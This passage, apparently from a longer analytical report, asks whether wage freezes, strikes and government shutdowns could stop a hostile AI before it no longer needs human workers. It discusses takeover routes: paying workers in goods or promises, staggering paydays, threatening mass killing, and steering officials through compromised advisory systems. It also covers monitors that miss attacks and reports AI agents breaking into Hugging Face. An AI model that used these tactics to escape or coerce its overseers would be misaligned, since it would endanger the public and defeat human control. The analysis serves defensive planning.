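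Even a verified name shows only who holds the account. Luna, the AI shop manager in San Francisco, pays with a company card that investigators can trace to Andon Labs. If a hostile AI took over Luna, they would trace its payments to the same blameless company. A signed authorization also cannot show whether an AI tricked the person who signed it.

The hiring website RentAHuman holds an employer's payment in escrow until the job is done. It offers identity badges to workers, who receive the money, but its labels for employers are nearly useless. Because the site holds the money, a court could order it to stop all payments without first working out which employers were AIs, although this would also stop payments from honest employers.

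### Wages a freeze would miss

A firm captured by a misaligned AI pays its staff from an ordinary bank account in its own name, using legitimate revenue from its customers, so it would pass any identity check. Authorities could freeze the account only after discovering the capture, and the freeze would stop the pay of line crews and clerks who had done nothing wrong.

Iraq faced a version of this choice after the Islamic State captured Mosul. For about a year, the government kept paying teachers, doctors and other public employees there, and the Islamic State took a share of their salaries. The government stopped the payments in the summer of 2015, which deprived the group of income but also left many families with nothing.

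An AI could also give workers food, fuel, medicine or protection instead of money. The Islamic State's food handouts show that goods can partly replace wages, and such goods would be worth more if an AI's attacks had made them scarce. In Shulman's scenario, where only the AI has the cure for a virus, a dose would be worth more to a worker than any salary, and banks couldn't block it. Somebody would still have to make and deliver the doses, though, and police could intercept them. The AI could also promise money or safety after the takeover, which wouldn't require it to deliver anything beforehand.

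### Doubt about the next payday

A freeze does not have to stop every payment to drive workers away, because workers also need to believe that the next payment will arrive. For small jobs, though, people seem to tolerate a lot of doubt. One of the researchers who studied RentAHuman followed an Instagram page for a listing and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 35 of the 37 tasks marked as completed showed no worker hired, which may mean that some posters took the work without paying. The site's listings had still attracted almost 51,000 applications.

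Losing $25 is a nuisance, but a technician on $50,000 a year who isn't paid loses about $4,200 a month. If only half of her payments got through, an AI would have to double her salary to offer the same expected income. A rich AI could afford that. A risk to her savings would be harder to make up for. Suppose she has $40,000 saved, and each monthly payment from the AI carries a 10 percent chance that the authorities will trace it and confiscate her savings. Her expected loss is $4,000 a month, nearly all of her pay.

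The AI could pay in advance, but then a worker could take the money and leave. Each side would have trouble trusting the other, and because the AI could not sue, it would have few peaceful ways to solve this problem.

A missed payday might also help workers coordinate. If nobody's wages arrive on Friday, each worker knows that all the others are unpaid too, and can guess that they are thinking about leaving. In Morris and Shin's model, public news like this influences people's decisions more than private news does. An AI would have good reason to stagger its paydays, or to keep enough cash near its most important sites to pay workers there for the first few weeks.

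### Harm to bystanders

Wide freezes hurt people who have nothing to do with the target. After the theft, Binance stopped withdrawals for its 335 million registered users and expected to resume them within 48 hours. Daodu (2026) reports in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* that some of the wallets stablecoin issuers froze did not belong to the hackers.

Freezing a whole country's money does far more harm. When the Taliban took Afghanistan in August 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves. Banks ran short of cash and limited withdrawals, and many teachers and health workers went unpaid for months. The economy shrank by about a fifth that year, though the sudden loss of foreign aid caused much of the decline. The Taliban stayed in power, collected customs duties and were soon paying government salaries again.

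Automatic screening could cause similar trouble on a smaller scale. Suppose 10,000 of the roughly 160 million workers in the United States are working for a hostile AI, and a bank filter catches 90 percent of them while wrongly blocking one innocent worker in 1,000. The filter would stop the wages of 9,000 people who work for the AI and about 160,000 who don't. During a war, many people might accept that for a week or two. They would be less patient if the AI's hostility were still in dispute, and a government that kept blocking innocent workers' wages would soon be under pressure to turn the filter off.

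Delaying payments would do less harm than blocking them. Banks could hold large payments to new recipients for a day while somebody checked them, which most businesses could survive. But this would do little against an employer that had been paying the same people for years.

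## How fast societies mobilize after a surprise attack

Strikes and frozen wages hurt a misaligned AI only if they take effect while it still needs people. The fifth premise of the optimist argument is that they would take effect in time, as would whatever soldiers, utilities and factories do to defend everyone else. Past emergencies give some idea of how long such responses take.

A society's response runs on four clocks, which all start when the harm does:

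- **Recognition:** how long it takes leaders to understand that they face an attack or an emergency.
- **Legal authority:** how long it takes before somebody has the power to order a response.
- **First physical action:** how long it takes before people do something that gets in the threat's way.
- **Full industrial effort:** how long it takes factories or new organizations to supply what the response needs.

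### Five emergencies

Most of the dates for five well-known cases come from official records: Congress's 1946 report on Pearl Harbor, the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the Israeli army's 2025 inquiries, Ukraine's presidential decrees and the World Health Organization's (WHO) COVID-19 timeline.

| Start of the harm | Recognition | Legal authority | First physical action | Full industrial effort | Main record |
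|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, December 7, 1941 | Minutes | 27 hours (declaration of war, December 8) | Minutes (anti-aircraft fire) | About 2 years (arms output peaked in late 1943) | Congress |
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 17 minutes (second crash) | Already in place for closing the airspace | 56 minutes (order to land every plane) | 14 months (federal screeners at all airports, November 2002) | 9/11 Commission |
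| Hamas attack on Israel, October 7, 2023 | Minutes in the villages, hours at headquarters | That night (cabinet vote for war) | Minutes (local guards); 2 days (300,000 reservists) | Over 15 months (new bomb-materials plant ordered in January 2025) | Israeli army |
| Invasion of Ukraine, February 24, 2022 | Immediate | Same morning (martial law) | Same morning | About 2 years (mass production of drones, 2024) | Presidential decrees |
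| COVID-19 in the United States, from the first report on December 31, 2019 | About 3 weeks (spread between people confirmed, January 20) | 31 days (health emergency); 73 days (national emergency, March 13) | 33 days (entry limits); 79 days (first statewide stay-at-home order) | Almost 16 months (vaccines open to all adults, April 2021) | WHO |

People can respond to an attack before their superiors approve the response. On September 11, 2001, Ben Sliney, the national operations manager at the Federal Aviation Administration's command center, ordered every aircraft in the country to land. It was his first day in the job, and he did not wait for approval. About 4,500 planes landed safely. The military needed permission from the White House to shoot down hijacked planes, which reached its air defense commanders at 10:31 a.m., 28 minutes after the last of the four hijacked planes had crashed.

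The passengers on that last plane, United Flight 93, may be the best example for the optimists. Airlines had assumed that hijackers wanted to bargain, so they trained their crews to cooperate. Hijackers took over Flight 93 at 9:28, and passengers who phoned their families learned that other planes had flown into buildings. At 9:57, knowing that cooperation would not save them, the passengers attacked the cockpit. But there were only a few dozen of them, all in one cabin, where they could talk to each other.

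The five cases also exclude countries that lost before they could mobilize. Denmark, for example, recognized the German invasion of April 9, 1940 at once and surrendered within hours.

### Why clear attacks drew faster responses

An attack with bombs and tanks is hard to dispute once it begins. On the morning of February 24, 2022, people in Kyiv needed no proof that Russia was invading, and doing nothing was obviously worse than following almost any order the government might give. Before some surprise attacks, though, people missed or dismissed warning signs. An American destroyer sank a Japanese submarine outside Pearl Harbor more than an hour before the air raid, and radar operators saw the planes coming, but an officer took them for American bombers. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas battle plan more than a year before the October 7 attack,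 and that officials had judged it beyond the group's abilities.

COVID-19 began as a few dozen cases of pneumonia in one Chinese city. Closing schools in January would have caused major disruption immediately to prevent deaths that nobody could yet see. Governments had few tests, so the official count was far below the real number of infections. Waiting was also more harmful than it seemed, because if infections double every three days, a 15-day delay multiplies them by 32.

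Recognition can also be fast. Taiwan began inspecting passengers from Wuhan on December 31, 2019, the day of the first report. It had been through SARS, a related disease, in 2003, and had written plans for the next outbreak. Prior experience also helped Sliney's order work, since controllers already knew how to land planes, even if they had never landed all of them at once.

Speed brings mistakes too. On the night after the Pearl Harbor raid, nervous gunners there shot down several American fighters.

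An AI's hostility could resemble either kind of emergency. If robots shot people in several cities, societies would start mobilizing much as they do after an air raid. A string of unexplained blackouts would look more like the early spread of COVID-19 in January 2020.

### Why industry took longer

Producing bombers takes much longer than voting to declare war, because it requires buildings, machine tools, trained workers and thousands of parts. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and reached its goal of one bomber an hour in 1944. American factories made about 48,000 aircraft in 1942 and 96,000 in 1944. They had a head start because the government had begun rearming in 1940.

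Rich countries have not become much quicker at mobilizing. In March 2023, a year after Russia's invasion, the European Union promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within 12 months. It delivered about half of them on time.

Societies can stop activities much faster than they can start new ones. Detroit ended civilian car production in February 1942, two months after Pearl Harbor. On September 11, 2001, less than an hour after the first crash, Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, ordered all civilian flights over the country to land. This difference favors optimism about how people would respond to a hostile AI, because the first measures against it would mostly involve switching things off.

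### What governments could do on the first day

A government could order AI companies to shut down their models, tell utilities to disconnect data centers, and stop shipments of chips and robots. The United States came close to ordering a shutdown in June 2026, for a much smaller reason. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use the company's Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill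 switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

S&P Global (2026) reported that an official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. A government can therefore take legal action very quickly, even before the evidence supports it. Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way around Fable's safeguards that exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and the department lifted the controls before the end of June. The company cooperated, its other models stayed online, and the two models did not resist. If an AI were running on stolen or secretly rented servers, the government would have no company to send an order to.

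The Commerce Department used the same kind of letter in August 2022 to immediately block sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Blocking sales this way would slow an AI's growth without shutting down the chips it already had.

Cutting the power to an AI's data centers would take effect within minutes, or within days where backup generators took over. A 2025 Texas law requires many new large electricity users, including data centers, to have equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them in an emergency. Legislators were concerned about power shortages, but the equipment would work just as well against an AI if someone knew which buildings to disconnect.

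Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that no single plug turns off an AI system spread across many computers. Companies have been building partial substitutes. At OpenAI, staff who receive an alert about a dangerous agent must now pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule helps only if monitoring detects the attack. OpenAI thinks its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios reports that Anthropic tested its own monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, and that it caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time.

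### Plans and powers in late 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an AI killed at least ten people, caused $100 million of damage, interfered with an order to turn it off, or escaped its developer's control in some other way. A company could appeal, but would have to obey during the appeal or face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee when PolicyRisk summarized it in *AI Kill Switch Act*.

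The bill would cover only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It would also exclude incidents during structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so lawyers could argue about whether the bill would have applied to it.

Even less is in place across borders. In September, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In mid-November, the channel still had no public start date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' follow-up, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but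 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### RAND's exercises and last resorts

RAND has come closer than most organizations to rehearsing the first week after an AI attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which 50 participants, 17 of them current or former officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, an unknown attacker has hacked vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the advisers learn that AI agents were responsible and are now spreading around the world and taking control of factories.

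The advisers wanted to prepare for a war over Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but wanted China's urgent help in locking down networks if a rogue AI was. A government could not easily do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might make the right response impossible by the second week. Participants found some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised and strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure.

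The participants also thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down robots and other machines selectively and had no plan for doing so. In two of the exercises, they discussed what to tell the public. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that people would smash equipment the country needed. These opinions come from a role-playing game in which the scenario revealed the correct culprit after a week, and real investigators might not identify the culprit that quickly.

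Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looked at what the United States could do alone if an AI had already spread worldwide. He considered three options:

- **Nuclear explosions in space**, whose electromagnetic pulses can damage electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary walls might still protect many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.
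- **Shutting down the internet.** The network has so many alternative routes that a capable AI could probably find some that still worked, while hospitals and banks lost theirs.
- **Releasing other AI programs** to hunt the rogue AI or to use up the computing power it needs. He thought this relatively more promising, but speculative, and people might lose control of the hunters too.

Vermeer concluded that none of these is likely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. His conclusion weakens the fifth premise less than it may seem to, because he was considering an AI that might already be able to survive without human maintainers. He also left out local measures such as cutting power to data centers, which are the most likely to work during the period of dependence.

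### What could delay action

Switching off an AI may also switch off services that people need. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines needed about five days to recover. A deliberate shutdown of the largest AI systems could be worse if hospitals, banks and power companies had come to depend on them. The AI Kill Switch Act would make officials consider this risk and whether they could move users to backups or earlier versions. RAND's Jackson (2026) argues more broadly, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. If hospitals could run without AI for a week, for example, the government would have that long to act.

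Compromised advice could delay the response without anyone noticing. Officials choosing which data centers to disconnect would probably ask an AI to analyze the network traffic. If the hostile AI controlled that system, it could steer them toward the wrong data centers or recommend another day of study. Participants in one of the RAND exercises worried that it might also have compromised the phones and email officials would use to coordinate, whereas Ben Sliney could trust his radar screens and telephone when he ordered flights over the United States to land on September 11, 2001.

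Rival governments each have a reason to wait for the other to act. Suppose half of an AI's servers are in the United States and half are in China. If only one country shuts down its half, it loses its AI-run industry and defenses while the hostile AI keeps running in the other country. They might stop the AI by acting together, but each would need to verify that the other had shut down its half. Smith and colleagues found that participants hoped for cooperation but also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

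A threat of mass killing could delay even governments that knew enough to act. In his interview with Patel, Shulman asked whether a country would destroy the server farms once an AI had shown that it could kill most of the country's people. Patel thought governments should accept even terrible losses rather than hand over power for good. Shulman replied that they would be weighing certain death now against the chance that they could catch up later or that the AI's promises were true. At first the AI might demand only that nobody interfere while it built robots that could survive without people. A government that agreed would be giving the AI the time it lacked, which bears directly on the fifth premise.

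Such threats have worked before, though not always. Germany bombed Rotterdam on May 14, 1940, killing more than 800 people, and threatened to do the same to Utrecht. The Dutch commander surrendered that day. Britain kept fighting through months of bombing that killed over 40,000 civilians. The Dutch army was already losing, while Britain still had a navy, an air force and the English Channel.

Shulman also thought an AI might be harder to deter than a country, since it might not care about losing individual copies as long as a few survived with the means to rebuild. But he acknowledged that rebuilding would take either enormous facilities or much better technology than exists today. Until an AI has one or the other, its threat to release a virus is less believable, because the virus would also kill its own staff, as Lee pointed out. The threat would be more believable if the AI could protect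 the workers it needed, and even if it couldn't, a frightened government might not want to risk defying it.

### An illustrative race

Suppose ten million people are working for an AI when its hostility becomes known. It needs only one million of them, and automation halves that need every six months. Within a month, strikes, arrests and blocked wages leave it with 500,000 workers.

At the end of that month the AI needs about 890,000 people, so it is 390,000 short. Its need falls to 500,000 six months after exposure, so the shortfall lasts about five months. If the AI can run short-handed for three months on stored fuel and spare parts, it starts to fail two months before automation would have closed the gap.

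More generally, if *N* is the number of workers the AI needs at exposure, *L* the number who stay, *h* the months it takes to halve the need and *d* the months the withdrawal takes, then:

length of shortfall ≈ *h* × log₂(*N*/*L*) − *d*

The logarithm is the number of times the need must halve before the remaining workers are enough. If it is zero or negative, there is no shortfall.

| One change to the example | Length of shortfall | Does the AI survive? |
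|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 months | No |
| It needs 10,000 people at exposure | None | Yes |
| It needs 2 million people at exposure | 11 months | No |
| 250,000 people stay | 11 months | No |
| 900,000 people stay | None | Yes |
| Its need halves every 3 months | 2 months | Yes |
| Its need halves every 12 months | 11 months | No |
| The withdrawal takes 3 months | About 3 months | Too close to call |
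| Its stocks last 6 months | 5 months | Yes |

The number of people the AI needs, compared with the number who stay, matters most. An AI that needs 10,000 people is unharmed when 9.5 million leave. Even one that needs a million is barely affected by losing 91 percent of its workforce, because it began with ten times as many people as it needed. The number needed is also the input that experts know least about. Estimates run from tens of millions to a thousand or fewer, whereas plausible values for the delay or the stocks differ by much less.

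The next factors are the speed of automation and then how long governments take to act. If they took 73 days, as long as the United States took to declare a national emergency over COVID-19, and workers took another month to withdraw, the shortfall would last only about 2.6 months, and the AI's stocks would cover it.

The example also assumes the AI's stocks would last a fixed time, which may make its position look worse than it would be. If stored supplies could replace missing workers one for one, the five-month shortfall would total about 880,000 worker-months, less than one month of the work the AI needed at exposure. But stored parts cannot replace the technicians who fit them, so how much the stocks would help depends on which workers have left.

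A smaller workforce would also build robots more slowly, so the AI's need for human workers would fall more slowly than the example assumes. Five months is too short for a full industrial effort, so governments would have to rely on weapons, switches and laws they already had. They could slow the decline further by ordering robot factories and chip shipments to stop, which would not require new industry. If the order doubled the halving time to a year, the shortfall would last 11 months instead of five, even if no more workers walked out.
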